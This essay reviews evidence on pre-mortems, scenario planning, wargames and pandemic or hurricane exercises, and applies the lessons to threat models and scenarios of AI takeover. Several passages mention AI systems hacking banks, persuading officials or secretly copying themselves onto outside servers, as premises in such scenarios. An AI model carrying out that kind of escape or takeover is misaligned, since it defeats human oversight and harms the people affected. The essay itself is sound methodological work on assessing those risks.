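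Pre-mortems in government may leave no list of predicted dangers to check. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) ran pre-mortems on American national security plans "in a trusted group and without a written record", partly because they feared leaks to the press or Congress. Miller also led an outside team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007, and reports that the team learned something new from every pre-mortem. He may well be right, but nobody can tell how many of the dangers were real without the lists.

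### Asking what stopped the attack

Klein's exercise starts from a plan and assumes that it failed. In a threat model, the plan is the attacker's. Defenders who run an ordinary pre-mortem on their own safeguards assume that the harm happened and ask how, so they will mostly find paths to harm that the threat model omitted. To find obstacles that it omitted, they need to invert the exercise by assuming that the attack, or the AI takeover, was attempted and failed, and asking what stopped it.

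The inverted version appears to be untested. The most similar method that has been tested is the crystal ball, which Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996) describe in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* as a way to train army officers. An officer picks a judgment he feels sure of, imagines that an infallible crystal ball has told him it is wrong, and explains how that could be. The crystal ball then rejects his explanation and he has to find another, until his list of explanations seems thorough.

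One officer was certain that an enemy force would cross a river at a particular shallow point. The exercise produced nine ways he could be wrong. One was that the enemy had no equipment for crossing rivers, which is an omitted obstacle. Others were that the enemy could cross elsewhere or fly over the river, which are omitted paths. "Your prediction is wrong" therefore prompts a broader range of answers than "the attack failed", which better suits an author who wants only obstacles. But rejecting each explanation and asking for another is worth borrowing, because people might otherwise stop at the first obstacle that seems sufficient.

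Cohen and colleagues gave 29 officers 90 minutes of training and compared them with 8 untrained officers at another base. Both groups then judged assessments of a fictional island war. The trained officers gave more arguments (2.3 per question against 1.6), and experts rated their arguments slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. On two of the eight problems, the trained officers' judgments were significantly closer to those of a retired general. His ratings were only expert opinion, though, and agreed only moderately with those of the study's other expert. The training covered both the crystal ball technique and handling conflicting evidence, so any benefit may not have come from the crystal ball.

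Research on a simpler technique, "consider the opposite", suggests that the inversion may help. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* cites Hirt and Markman's finding that considering any alternative outcome, not only the opposite one, had similar benefits. If so, an author might gain as much by imagining that the attack half succeeded or took ten years longer than planned.

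Listing reasons for failure made the students doubt the lockdown plan, and the inverted exercise will probably also make an attack seem less likely, whether or not the obstacles are real. An author should check whether each listed obstacle is real, and shouldn't lower the estimate merely because the list is long.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give people the plans for real attacks that failed, without saying how the attacks ended. Half of the participants would explain what stopped each attack, the other half would write an ordinary critique, and the researchers would count how many of the real obstacles each group named. They should also include some attacks that succeeded, because none of the obstacles people list for those was enough to stop the attacker.

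## The record of scenario planning

In scenario planning, a team describes several different futures and asks how its plan would do in each, whereas in a pre-mortem it imagines one bad ending for the plan. Governments have used scenario planning since the 1950s and companies since the late 1960s, mostly for decisions that take decades to play out, such as where to build a port. Few people have examined its record. Existing studies show that scenarios change what people think, but offer much weaker evidence that they make people's judgments more accurate. Scenario writers also often leave out surprises.

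### Two axes and four stories

Most practitioners use the scenario-axis method, according to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review of research on scenarios. A port authority might use it like this:

1. The planners list the driving forces that will shape the port's future, such as world trade, fuel prices and new shipping routes.
2. They pick the two that seem most important and most uncertain, say trade and fuel prices.
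3. They draw these two as crossing axes, which gives four quadrants: trade grows or shrinks, and fuel is cheap or expensive.
4. They write a story for each quadrant about how the world gets there.
5. They test each proposed investment against all four stories. A dock that would pay for itself in all of them is a robust investment, while one that pays only if trade grows is a bet on trade.

Choosing the axes is harder than it sounds. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt, whose work the agency summarises, sat in on more than 20 meetings of a scenario project at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research. The staff had consulted stakeholders in several rounds to find the two most important forces, but the stakeholders largely rejected the idea of having only two. Staff members then disagreed about whether the axes should structure the final scenarios or only help develop them and then be dropped.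 They never resolved the disagreement, and published several documents that treated the axes differently.

### What could count as failure

Practitioners say scenarios are not forecasts. *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking*, a paper by researchers who favour the method, calls scenario planning "explicitly not about prediction". Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, their introduction to a special issue of a management journal.

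This defence is partly right. If a team writes four incompatible scenarios, at least three will not come true, so it makes no sense to count each one as a failed prediction. But if those misses are not evidence against the method, a scenario that comes true is not evidence for it either, and the method's reputation rests largely on a famous success.

Choosing four stories also implies that those futures deserve more attention than the ones left out. If the real future resembles none of them, the set has failed, even though no single story was a forecast. Hulme and Dessai (2008), whom the European Environment Agency cites, used British climate scenarios published between 1991 and 2002 to propose three ways to judge scenarios: whether the future turned out as envisaged, whether the decisions people made held up, and whether people learned anything. *The Critical Role of History in Scenario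 Thinking* lists similar aims for the method: understanding causes, challenging conventional thinking and improving decisions. Researchers can check whether a scenario exercise failed at any of these.

The claim that a scenario is plausible is harder to test, since an author can call almost any story plausible. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle to defend the use of plausibility instead of probability. Planners who take this view could still make their picture of the world easier to refute by writing down which developments would greatly surprise them. If one of those then happened, it would count against that picture.

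Some climate researchers want probabilities as well. Morgan and Keith (2008) argued that a handful of emissions scenarios without probabilities is not a useful guide to policy. Parson and colleagues (2007) thought probabilities help most when the scenarios differ in a few measurable quantities and the readers are numerous and varied, and least when the scenarios are rich stories for a small, known group. A published AI takeover scenario is usually a rich story for a large and varied readership, so by their criteria the readership favors including probabilities and the story format does not.

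### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

Royal Dutch Shell was the first company known to use scenario planning, and Pierre Wack led the work there in the early 1970s. When the price of oil jumped in 1973, Shell is said to have coped better than its competitors because Wack's team had prepared its managers for such a shock. The story made the method famous. Few firms had used scenarios before 1974, but by 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they did (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*).

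The usual source for the story is an article Wack published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, twelve years after the shock. He was describing his own work and knew how things had turned out, but his account is less flattering than the legend. He reported that Shell's early scenarios, which covered a range of possible futures, interested managers a great deal but did not affect their decisions. His team had to fit later scenarios to the particular worries of line managers and ask the managers how they would respond.

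Wack's account suggests that scenarios can get managers to think about a danger if planners work at it for years. Testing the larger claim, that scenarios made Shell do better in 1973, would require the scenarios exactly as they stood before the shock, the weight they gave to a sharp price rise, and a list of decisions that Shell would have made differently without them. It would also require knowing how other companies did with their own scenarios, but so few used them before 1974 that there is hardly anyone to compare.

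Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, a review of 137 articles, doubt that Shell's experience would carry over to most firms. Shell put a great deal of money, staff time and data into the method, and needed many rounds before it had any effect on the company. McKiernan, in *Scenario Thinking*, reports archival research that found early British work on scenarios for public policy, which many histories leave out. This suggests that the standard history of the field is selective, though it doesn't show whether Shell foresaw the oil shock.

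### Do scenario users perform better?

In a review for the European Environment Agency, RAND Corporation researchers examined 52 sources that evaluated scenarios in some way. They found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims made about the method's benefits. The few studies of its effects were generally favourable. But much of the literature consists of case studies, and those on business planning mostly describe a single exercise and report that it succeeded. The researchers found no study that tested, some years after a scenario exercise, whether the organisations' strategies had proved robust.

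They found one study that measured company performance. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) compared firms that used scenarios with firms that didn't in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. The agency summarized the study as showing that scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital, but another reviewer, Harries, described the results for water companies as mixed. Among the IT firms, scenario users did better on profit and return on investment, but the link with customer-related measures was weaker. Balarezo and Nielsen add that the sample was small, that the study didn't control for important variables, and that scenario users did worse on some non-financial measures.

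Even a clear correlation between scenario planning and performance would be hard to interpret because, as Phadnis and colleagues point out, stronger firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning. A consultancy that is losing clients, for example, probably can't pay people to think about the next twenty years. Balarezo and Nielsen found only one other study of performance, based on interviews with top managers at nine companies. The interviews gave some evidence that scenarios had helped, but the managers were judging their own companies' efforts.

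Scenarios can also fail because nobody acts on them. Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), whom the agency cites, found that managers may reject scenarios that describe threats they have no way to answer. Readers may reject scenarios of an AI takeover for the same reason. Chermack and colleagues describe a case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial and foreign spaceflight. Many of the center's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, though a private company would fly NASA astronauts into orbit in 2020. At a retreat in 2006, the leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, in which the center kept its traditional role.

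This case meets the standards for a catch fairly well, since the team raised the possibility years in advance and gave it a central place. The center eventually adopted one of the team's ideas, which was to act as a link between NASA and its commercial and foreign partners. But the account comes from a study whose leader had spent more than thirty years at NASA and knew the outcome, and it is hard to say how much of the later change was due to the scenarios.

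Requiring companies to write scenarios doesn't seem to solve the problem. Chermack and colleagues also summarise a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 major Australian companies. Most gave little detail about how they built the scenarios or how the results informed their strategy, and only some showed a concrete change in investments, business models or risk management. Assumptions varied so widely between companies that they could pick favourable futures.

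### How surprises get left out

Planners often recommend scenarios as a way to prepare for surprises. In 1999 a US commission on national security, headed by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, reviewed 20 scenario studies on its subject. Five followed Shell's method closely and six used variants of it. According to a summary of the review, all 20 tended to extrapolate current concerns and rarely explored anything that could produce startling change. This finding came two years before the attacks of September 2001, so hindsight about them could not have influenced it. People could imagine such a danger at the time, since the commission warned of large terrorist attacks on the United States in its main report.

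Van Notten and colleagues (2005) looked for discontinuities, meaning sudden breaks with existing trends, in 22 scenario studies and found them in only 11. Ten of those 11 had used intuitive methods such as group discussion. None of the studies based on computer models contained a discontinuity, probably because a modeller projects past relationships forward, so a break appears only if the modeller decides to add one. The count doesn't show whether the discontinuities were the right ones, so a study full of wild events that never happen would have scored well.

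More recent work is also discouraging. Bacon (2012), cited by Balarezo and Nielsen, analyzed 13 scenario studies about the future of Russia and found that the scenarios were too similar from study to study. They usually amounted to a best case, a worst case, more of the same, and some regional variation.

Postma and Liebl (2005) blame the axis method for part of this, arguing that it systematically excludes developments that look paradoxical because its users reject them as inconsistent. If planners list ten uncertain forces, each of which could go one of two ways, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. The two axes fix two of the forces, which leaves 256 combinations in each quadrant. The planners write a story about one combination per quadrant, and they will naturally choose one in which the other eight forces seem to fit the quadrant's theme.

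Suppose the axes are the speed of AI progress and how well governments get along. In the quadrant with fast progress and hostile governments, the natural story is that every country drops its safety rules to win. Planners cut the story in which these governments race but still agree to ban one dangerous kind of system, because it looks inconsistent. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties while they were building missiles against each other. Here the method leaves out an obstacle to an AI takeover, and it can just as easily leave out a path to one, since few planners would put a takeover in the quadrant where progress is slow and governments cooperate.

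A force that nobody lists can't become an axis. Postma and Liebl suggest building scenarios from many trends instead of two forces, and deliberately adding elements that seem contradictory to see whether they really are. They also suggest starting from an unlikely future and asking what would have to happen to bring it about. According to the European Environment Agency, many planners consider such methods too time-consuming.

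### Experiments on people who use scenarios

People tend to be overconfident about their forecasts, and supporters of scenario planning say it reduces this overconfidence. The best-known evidence is from Schoemaker (1993). He asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as a firm's profit margin or market share, and to give a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, the students gave wider ranges. Schoemaker thinks scenarios work by using one bias, the conjunction fallacy, to offset another, the tendency to ignore futures that are hard to imagine.

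Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow. Ranges often are too narrow, but a forecast that a firm's margin will be between −50% and 50% is too wide to be useful. Schoemaker's experiment also had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) used one and found the opposite effect. They asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts five decades ahead, on subjects such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none.

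Tetlock's (2005) experiments on experts, which the economist Bryan Caplan summarised for Econlib (2006), showed the unpacking effect again. Tetlock asked specialists to imagine many possible futures for Canada, including its breakup, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, they rated every outcome as more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

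Dividing every figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100% and lower a 30% chance of some kind of breakup to 19%. But only someone who has estimated all the outcomes can make this correction. A reader who has studied one scenario and estimated its probability at 30% has no total to check that figure against.

The experts also raised their probabilities for events that never happened, so they became less accurate. Tetlock had found in other work that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. Here the foxes who specialised in the topic were the most misled, while the hedgehogs correctly dismissed the strange scenarios. This result depends heavily on the two cases. Canada did not break up, and an exercise that raises the probability of change will always look bad when little changes. If Tetlock had chosen a country that did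 break up, the same shift might have made the experts more accurate. But the total of 158% would have been an error whatever happened to Canada.

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenario planning at three workshops where transport agencies in the United States were planning for the next 30 years. The participants were experts such as company executives and government planners. Each was randomly assigned to one scenario and judged possible investments in roads, railways and ports, and then everyone heard about all the scenarios. At one workshop, held at a seaport, average confidence was 81% both before and after the exercise, although almost 70% of the individual judgments had changed.

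More worryingly, experts at the seaport who had spent the morning on only one scenario shifted their advice about the real world toward it. When they changed their minds about an investment that was useful in their scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour. When the investment was wasteful in their scenario, 69% of the changes were against it. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so getting a particular one was no evidence that it would come true. Anyone who reads a single detailed scenario, such as AI 2027, is in much the same position.

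At another workshop, the researchers asked 27 experts how firmly the government should commit to particular projects. The experts chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before the exercise and 50% of the time after hearing all the scenarios. This is one of the better results in the method's favour, because flexibility is sensible when the future is uncertain. But none of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. A day spent discussing uncertainty without scenarios might have had the same effect.

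Studies that ask participants how they or their organisations have changed give mixed results. Balarezo and Nielsen conclude that the evidence doesn't support the claim that scenarios change how people think, and *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* reports no significant change in participants' views of their organisation's agility.

### A test against real events

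*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the strongest experiment, in which forecasters had to predict real events. It randomly assigned volunteers in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario training took about 45 minutes and taught volunteers to imagine more futures and to use decision trees. The probability training taught them, for example, to start from the frequency of similar past events and to average several estimates. In the first year, the volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

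The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. These were the average scores in the first year for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

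| Training | Working alone, first week | Working alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Over the whole first year, people with scenario training were significantly more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were significantly more accurate than those with scenario training. Mellers and colleagues dropped the scenario training in the second year and kept the probability training.

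This is evidence that thinking in scenarios can improve forecasts, but the training differed from ordinary scenario planning. It warned people against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%, errors that Tetlock, one of the researchers, had found in his experts. The benefit may have come from those warnings as much as from imagining more futures. The questions also stayed open for only 102 days on average, while scenario planners usually look decades ahead.

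## Wargames and emergency exercises compared with the real events

In a wargame, different people play the opposing sides and the outcome depends on their decisions, whereas the author of a written scenario decides what every side does. Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, says that a thinking opponent is usually what makes a military exercise a wargame. Such an opponent has a reason to look for whatever the planner left out. But an umpire has to rule on whether the opponent's move works, and one who shares the planner's assumptions can reject a move that exposes the omission.

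Governments also rehearse for floods and epidemics, usually with no one playing an opponent. Real disasters soon followed several of these rehearsals, so we can compare the rehearsals with the real events.

### Players, rules and umpires

Caffrey traces the modern wargame to Baron von Reisswitz, a Prussian official who invented one in 1811. A turn went roughly like this:

1. Each player gave orders to an umpire.
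2. The umpire moved the units on a model of real terrain.
3. Where units fought, the umpire looked up the likely losses in tables that allowed for range, terrain and other factors, then rolled dice for the exact number.
4. The umpire told each player only what a commander would know at that point.

A wargame leaves out anything its tables don't cover. In the 1880s, General William T. Sherman refused to approve a wargame for the US Army because it treated soldiers as blocks of wood rather than people who feel fear. His objection was fair, because units in these games fought to the last man. A Saxon captain had already published rules to fix this in 1877, which set when a battered unit stops fighting.

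The tables were also slow to use, so in the 1870s some German officers replaced many of them with the judgment of experienced umpires. This worked except when a player outranked the umpire. Kaiser Wilhelm II liked to take part in the games, and according to Caffrey his side always won.

Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, similarly distinguishes games that follow fixed rules from games that umpires steer. In a steered game, the organisers may need a certain situation to arise by a certain turn, so the umpires work backwards to decide what must have happened to produce it. Rubel thinks such a game can still expose defects in a plan but can't show who would win.

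In *Wargames*, Haffa and Patton (2001) describe large games they had played in for the US Army, Navy and Air Force. The friendly side, called Blue, generally won. During one Air Force game the computers fell behind, and the assessors had to make up the damage from a missile attack on Blue's bases. Their estimate somewhat favoured Blue. But the games also revealed real obstacles. An Army game set 20 years ahead showed there was no practical way to store enough energy to run the proposed fighting vehicles for as long as the plan required.

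A wargame about an AI takeover would need a rule for how often an AI system succeeds when it tries to hack a bank or persuade an official. There are no records of such a conflict to base the rule on, so whoever writes it will largely decide how the game ends.

### The US Naval War College before 1941

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College repeatedly simulated a war with Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, a former student who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the war that followed, later said that because of these games "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikazes, the Japanese pilots who crashed their planes into ships. In *Professional wargaming*, Curry (2020) calls this remark the most common evidence for the games' value and dates it to a 1950 speech. A speaker at the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026) said that the familiar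 wording was settled only in 1962, in letters between the college and Nimitz.

Nimitz's praise is weak evidence that the wargames identified real threats in advance. He gave it from memory after the war, and it is very broad. If officers play enough games, the games will eventually cover nearly everything, including many things that never happen.

The surviving records are better evidence. Friedman (2017), in *Winning a Future War*, examined all the surviving games from the college's senior course, and his best example is from 1933. The war plan then called for the American fleet to steam straight to the Philippines. In the game the fleet beat the Japanese, but most of its battleships suffered underwater damage. Captain van Auken, who evaluated the games, pointed out that the southern Philippines had no dry docks, so the damaged ships would eventually sink at anchor, while the Japanese could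 go home for repairs. His report went to the head of the Navy, who replaced the plan with a step-by-step advance that seized island bases along the way, which is broadly how the United States later fought the war.

This was a successful warning by almost any standard. Van Auken described the obstacle specifically in writing eight years before the war and got the plan changed. At the Hoover event, Friedman added that an army officer had responded to the game by saying the Navy had been kidding itself for years about reaching Manila in time. As in Klein's example of a pre-mortem, somebody already knew at least part of the problem, and the exercise led people to act on it.

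Friedman credits the games with other preparations. They showed that a fleet would lose aircraft at a very high rate, so the Navy set up programmes to train enough replacement pilots. They also showed that bombs would often wreck carriers' flight decks, so the Navy looked for decks that crews could repair quickly. The Japanese did neither. Friedman was writing for the Navy's own history office and knew who had won. He says only that the games "seem" to have been a large part of the difference between the navies, and his comparison with two other navies can't rule out other causes.

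The college also missed a good deal. Friedman lists these gaps:

- It never predicted that carriers would replace battleships as the most important ships.
- None of its games had the United States defending Australia, so the Solomon Islands, where some of the hardest fighting took place, hardly came up.
- It didn't game a large submarine campaign against Japanese trade.
- Its rules were so complicated that players had far more time to think than they would in battle, which left them unprepared for the confusion of night fighting.

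The games included night torpedo attacks, but not the long-range torpedo that Japan had introduced in secret. Curry doesn't blame the designers for leaving out a weapon they had never heard of. Any threat model is limited by what its designers know, and a live opponent can't fix that when both players know the same facts.

The rule-writers did test some of their numbers. In gunnery exercises from 1929 to 1933, dive bombers hit a large target with 37.5% of their bombs. In 1936 the college cut this by a quarter, to 28%, to allow for the confusion of war. The figure for level bombers was 15%. The exercises partially validated the rules, but Friedman judges that the figures were still too optimistic. In the war, dive bombers could hit moving ships, but level bombers generally couldn't.

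### The rehearsal for Midway

In May 1942 the staff of the Japanese fleet rehearsed a plan to capture Midway, an American island base in the Pacific. The well-known account comes from a book by two Japanese officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. During the game, American bombers from the island attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' own planes were away. Okumiya, as umpire, rolled the dice and announced nine hits, which sank two carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, cut the hits to three, so only one carrier sank. He later let that carrier return for the next operation. On 4 June, American planes sank four Japanese carriers at Midway.

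There are reasons to be careful with this story, which has become a standard warning against rigged games. The two officers published it years after the defeat, when they had good reason to show that someone had seen it coming, and historians have since found Fuchida unreliable about other parts of the battle. Ugaki's ruling was also closer than the dice to what happened in the real battle. Planes based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly without hitting them, and dive bombers from American carriers sank them.

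The real failure was probably in the planning. American codebreakers had worked out the plan, and three American carriers were already waiting near Midway, but the Japanese expected them to arrive only after the attack had begun. Even if Ugaki was right about the number of hits, the staff had seen in the game that the Japanese carriers were in danger while their planes were away, and could have asked what else might attack them then. Friedman told the Hoover audience that the Japanese players carried out the operation and then asked whether anything could go wrong, whereas at Newport each side was free to ruin the other's plan.

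### Vietnam, and a fleet sunk on the first day

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff held Sigma II-64, a wargame about Vietnam, in September 1964. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. The American side bombed North Vietnam in stages, expecting it to give up its war in the South. The officials who played North Vietnam kept sending troops south instead, and the American side was drawn into a ground war.

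The United States began sustained bombing and landed its first combat troops in March 1965. By 1968 it had more than 500,000 troops in Vietnam, and the North was still fighting. Some of the people who decided to go ahead had already seen the main obstacle described in the game.

Their decision may have been reasonable at the time. The North Vietnamese players were Americans guessing how Hanoi would react, and a single game is weak evidence. LeMay, who favoured a far heavier attack from the start, could take the result as an argument only against bombing in stages. But officials who distrusted the game could have tested its result by deciding in advance how many months of bombing without effect would show that the North Vietnamese players had been right.

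Millennium Challenge 2002 was much larger, involving some 13,500 people and costing about $250 million. The US military ran it to test new ways of fighting a country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, then attacked first, with missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation, he sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier.

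The controllers refloated the ships and restarted the exercise. They then told Van Riper to switch on radars that the Americans could destroy, and forbade him to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. He stepped down as commander in protest. The organisers later acknowledged in their report that they had limited the enemy's freedom so much that the ending was scripted.

Restarting the game was defensible, because thousands of real troops had assembled for a three-week exercise and the military would have learned little by sending them home after the first attack. Restricting the enemy afterwards is harder to defend, because the military then said that the exercise had supported its new methods, even though the umpires had removed an obstacle the opponent had found. The invasion of Iraq the following year didn't show whether the attack would have worked against a real fleet, since Iraq had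 hardly any navy.

### Errors in declassified rules

Curry looked for errors in declassified professional wargames. According to one set of British rules from 1896, a frontal attack on artillery would cause heavy casualties but "should not be considered impracticable", four decades after cavalry had tried it with disastrous results in the Charge of the Light Brigade.

He also compared several tactical games from 1976 to 1984 that covered what seemed to be the same weapons and situations. The chance of a successful shot ranged from 6% to 96% in tank combat and from 26% to 83% for an anti-tank missile. A tank that fires three shots at 6% each hits at least once 17% of the time, while at 96% it is practically certain to hit. The games can't all have been right, and officers who trained on different ones would have learned opposite lessons about when to fight.

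Curry's most useful example is an obstacle that earlier wargames left out. NATO spent decades preparing for a Soviet invasion of West Germany. While playing a hobby game that tracked supplies, Curry noticed that the Soviet side didn't have enough trucks. A Soviet tank division had only 250 supply vehicles before 1973, compared with about 1,500 by 1980. He calculates that until the mid-1970s an invasion that met real resistance would have run out of supplies in three days. None of the earlier games he could find had included this problem.

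This suggests that the games made a Soviet victory look more likely than it was. But the invasion never happened, so the games can't be checked against a real one. Most of the large games from the period are also still secret or lost, and some of those may have counted the trucks.

Even accurate measurements can mislead when they are made under conditions that differ from the real event. Curry (2022), in *Ukraine 2022*, cites research by the military analyst David Rowland, who found that weapons perform about ten times worse in realistic exercises than on a firing range, and about ten times worse again in combat. A wargame designer who used hit rates from the range would overestimate hit rates in combat by a factor of about a hundred.

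### Games about Ukraine

Curry's 2020 study includes a 2003 commercial board game about Ukraine. Its designer assumed that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops and that NATO would immediately send as many. This was completely wrong compared with the small war that broke out in eastern Ukraine in 2014. In 2022, however, Russia invaded with about 150,000 troops, and NATO sent none. The game was now half right, so how accurate a scenario appears can depend heavily on when someone checks it.

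Three weeks into Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Curry reported that professional games had predicted a quick Ukrainian defeat, while a simple game he had designed some weeks before the war matched the slow pace of the fighting. He had taken his rates of advance from past wars, made city fighting slow and assumed that Russian supply would be poor. All his players were on the Russian side, so clever play by an opponent can't explain the result. He concedes that the professional games were better than his in every respect except accuracy, and that his result may have been luck.

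We should give this account limited weight because Curry doesn't name the professional games, nobody can check them while they remain secret, and he published his own success after seeing how the first weeks had gone. Still, his explanation is plausible and fits the example of the Soviet trucks. The games may have used current intelligence on what the Russian army owned without accounting for how well armies usually perform.

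The dispute over Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive shows how hard it is to tell whether a wargame was at fault when an operation fails. Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* describes eight tabletop games that American officers ran to test plans for the counteroffensive, which largely failed. Ukrainian officials concluded that wargames no longer worked in a war full of drones. Defenders of the games replied that Ukraine had not followed the plan the games had tested.

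### Predictions that were really assumptions

Halstead also examined three famous games from before the First World War and found that later writers had credited them with predictions that the games hadn't produced. In 1905 the British General Staff played a game whose starting scenario included a German invasion of Belgium. The invasion therefore can't have been a finding of the game, although a UK Ministry of Defence handbook says the game allowed Britain to anticipate Germany's war plan.

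The scenario also had Germany invading Belgium only after several months of war with France, and with a fairly small force. British planners came to expect this, and according to a historian Halstead cites, the assumption took years to eradicate. In 1914 Germany invaded Belgium in the first days of the war.

Halstead shows that a Russian game of April 1914 began with a German attack on Russia and was meant mainly to convince doubting generals that the existing plan was sound. The Russian side did well partly because the scenario sent three German corps away to France. Yet the game has a similar reputation among writers on wargaming, who say it showed that the Germans could defeat two Russian armies separately in East Prussia, as they did that August and September.

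People who read or play an AI takeover scenario could easily make the same mistake. If the scenario starts by assuming that an AI system has secretly copied itself onto outside servers, what follows may be worth studying, but the exercise is not evidence that such an escape is likely.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

An emergency exercise can teach officials things they need to know about their own organisations that don't depend on any prediction. Rubel mentions a game in which a state emergency agency learned that the law required it to request federal help formally, rather than expect it to arrive.

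In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) brought a few hundred officials together in Louisiana to plan for a fictional storm called Hurricane Pam. In the exercise, the storm pushed water over the New Orleans levees, flooded the city and killed more than 60,000 people. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded most of New Orleans.

Officials had therefore described the main danger in detail before it happened. They also knew that around 100,000 residents had no car. But they postponed much of the evacuation planning for those residents until later meetings, and FEMA was short of money for the follow-up work. When Katrina struck, thousands of people without transport were still in the city. A U.S. House committee later concluded that the government had not fully acted on the exercise's lessons.

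The planners had also expected water to flow over the levees, but in Katrina some levees broke, which let in far more water and made the flood harder to stop. Katrina killed about 1,800 people by the usual count, so the exercise's forecast of deaths was more than 30 times too high, partly because many more people left before the storm than the planners had assumed.

An official who relied on the exercise would have prepared for too many bodies and too few breaches. But an accurate forecast of either would have done little to help the people without cars, whose problem officials had already identified.

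### Pandemic exercises before COVID-19

Exercise Cygnus took place in Britain over three days in October 2016. About 950 people from government, health services and local authorities responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic expected to kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. The official report concluded that the country's plans and resources would not be sufficient for a severe pandemic. It warned in particular that care homes and other social care could not cope with the extra patients.

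The UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 found in 2024 that the government had completed only 8 of the exercise's 22 recommendations when the pandemic arrived. Officials had reassigned staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Care homes then suffered some of the worst losses of the pandemic's first months.

Crimson Contagion was a similar American exercise that ran from January to August 2019. In its scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. Participants found that federal agencies didn't know which of them was in charge, and that the country couldn't make enough masks and other protective equipment. Both problems appeared in early 2020. The British government had more than three years to act on its exercise, but the draft report on Crimson Contagion was dated October 2019, only three months before the first American case. That was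 enough time to settle who was in charge, but not to build mask factories.

Some obstacles never came up in either exercise because both were about influenza. British plans assumed that influenza would spread whatever anyone did, and Cygnus started in the seventh week of its pandemic, too late to test whether the country could stop the disease at the beginning. The participants planned how to treat the sick and manage the dead, and had no reason to plan a national lockdown or a testing programme for millions of people.

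Another British exercise, Exercise Alice, had come closer. It was held earlier in 2016 and was based on an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing, but the exercise was much smaller and had little influence on the main pandemic plan. Some people had therefore thought of the missing measures, but the government had given them very little weight.

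The death figures in both exercises were roughly the right size. The United States passed 586,000 COVID-19 deaths in the spring of 2021 and eventually recorded more than a million, while Britain recorded more than 200,000. The match is poor evidence for the models behind the exercises, because the real disease was different and governments fought it with measures the exercises had left out.

### Ranking countries by preparedness

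In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100 and Britain came second with 77.9. Both later had some of the highest Covid-19 death rates among rich countries. New Zealand, in 35th place, and Vietnam, in 50th, kept deaths very low in the first year of the pandemic.

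A 2022 analysis of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between such preparedness scores and rates of infection or death among the infected. Countries whose people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections. A few striking countries are weak evidence about the scores, and South Korea, for example, had ranked ninth and did well.

The team that produced the index replied that it measures what a country is able to do, not whether its leaders will do it. They added that the average score was only about 40 and that they had rated no country fully prepared. A 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, by researchers including some who had worked on the index, made a stronger defence. Many poor countries failed to record most of their COVID-19 deaths and have young populations, which made them look more successful than they were. After the researchers adjusted for both,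 countries with higher scores did tend to have fewer excess deaths, although the United States was still an exception.

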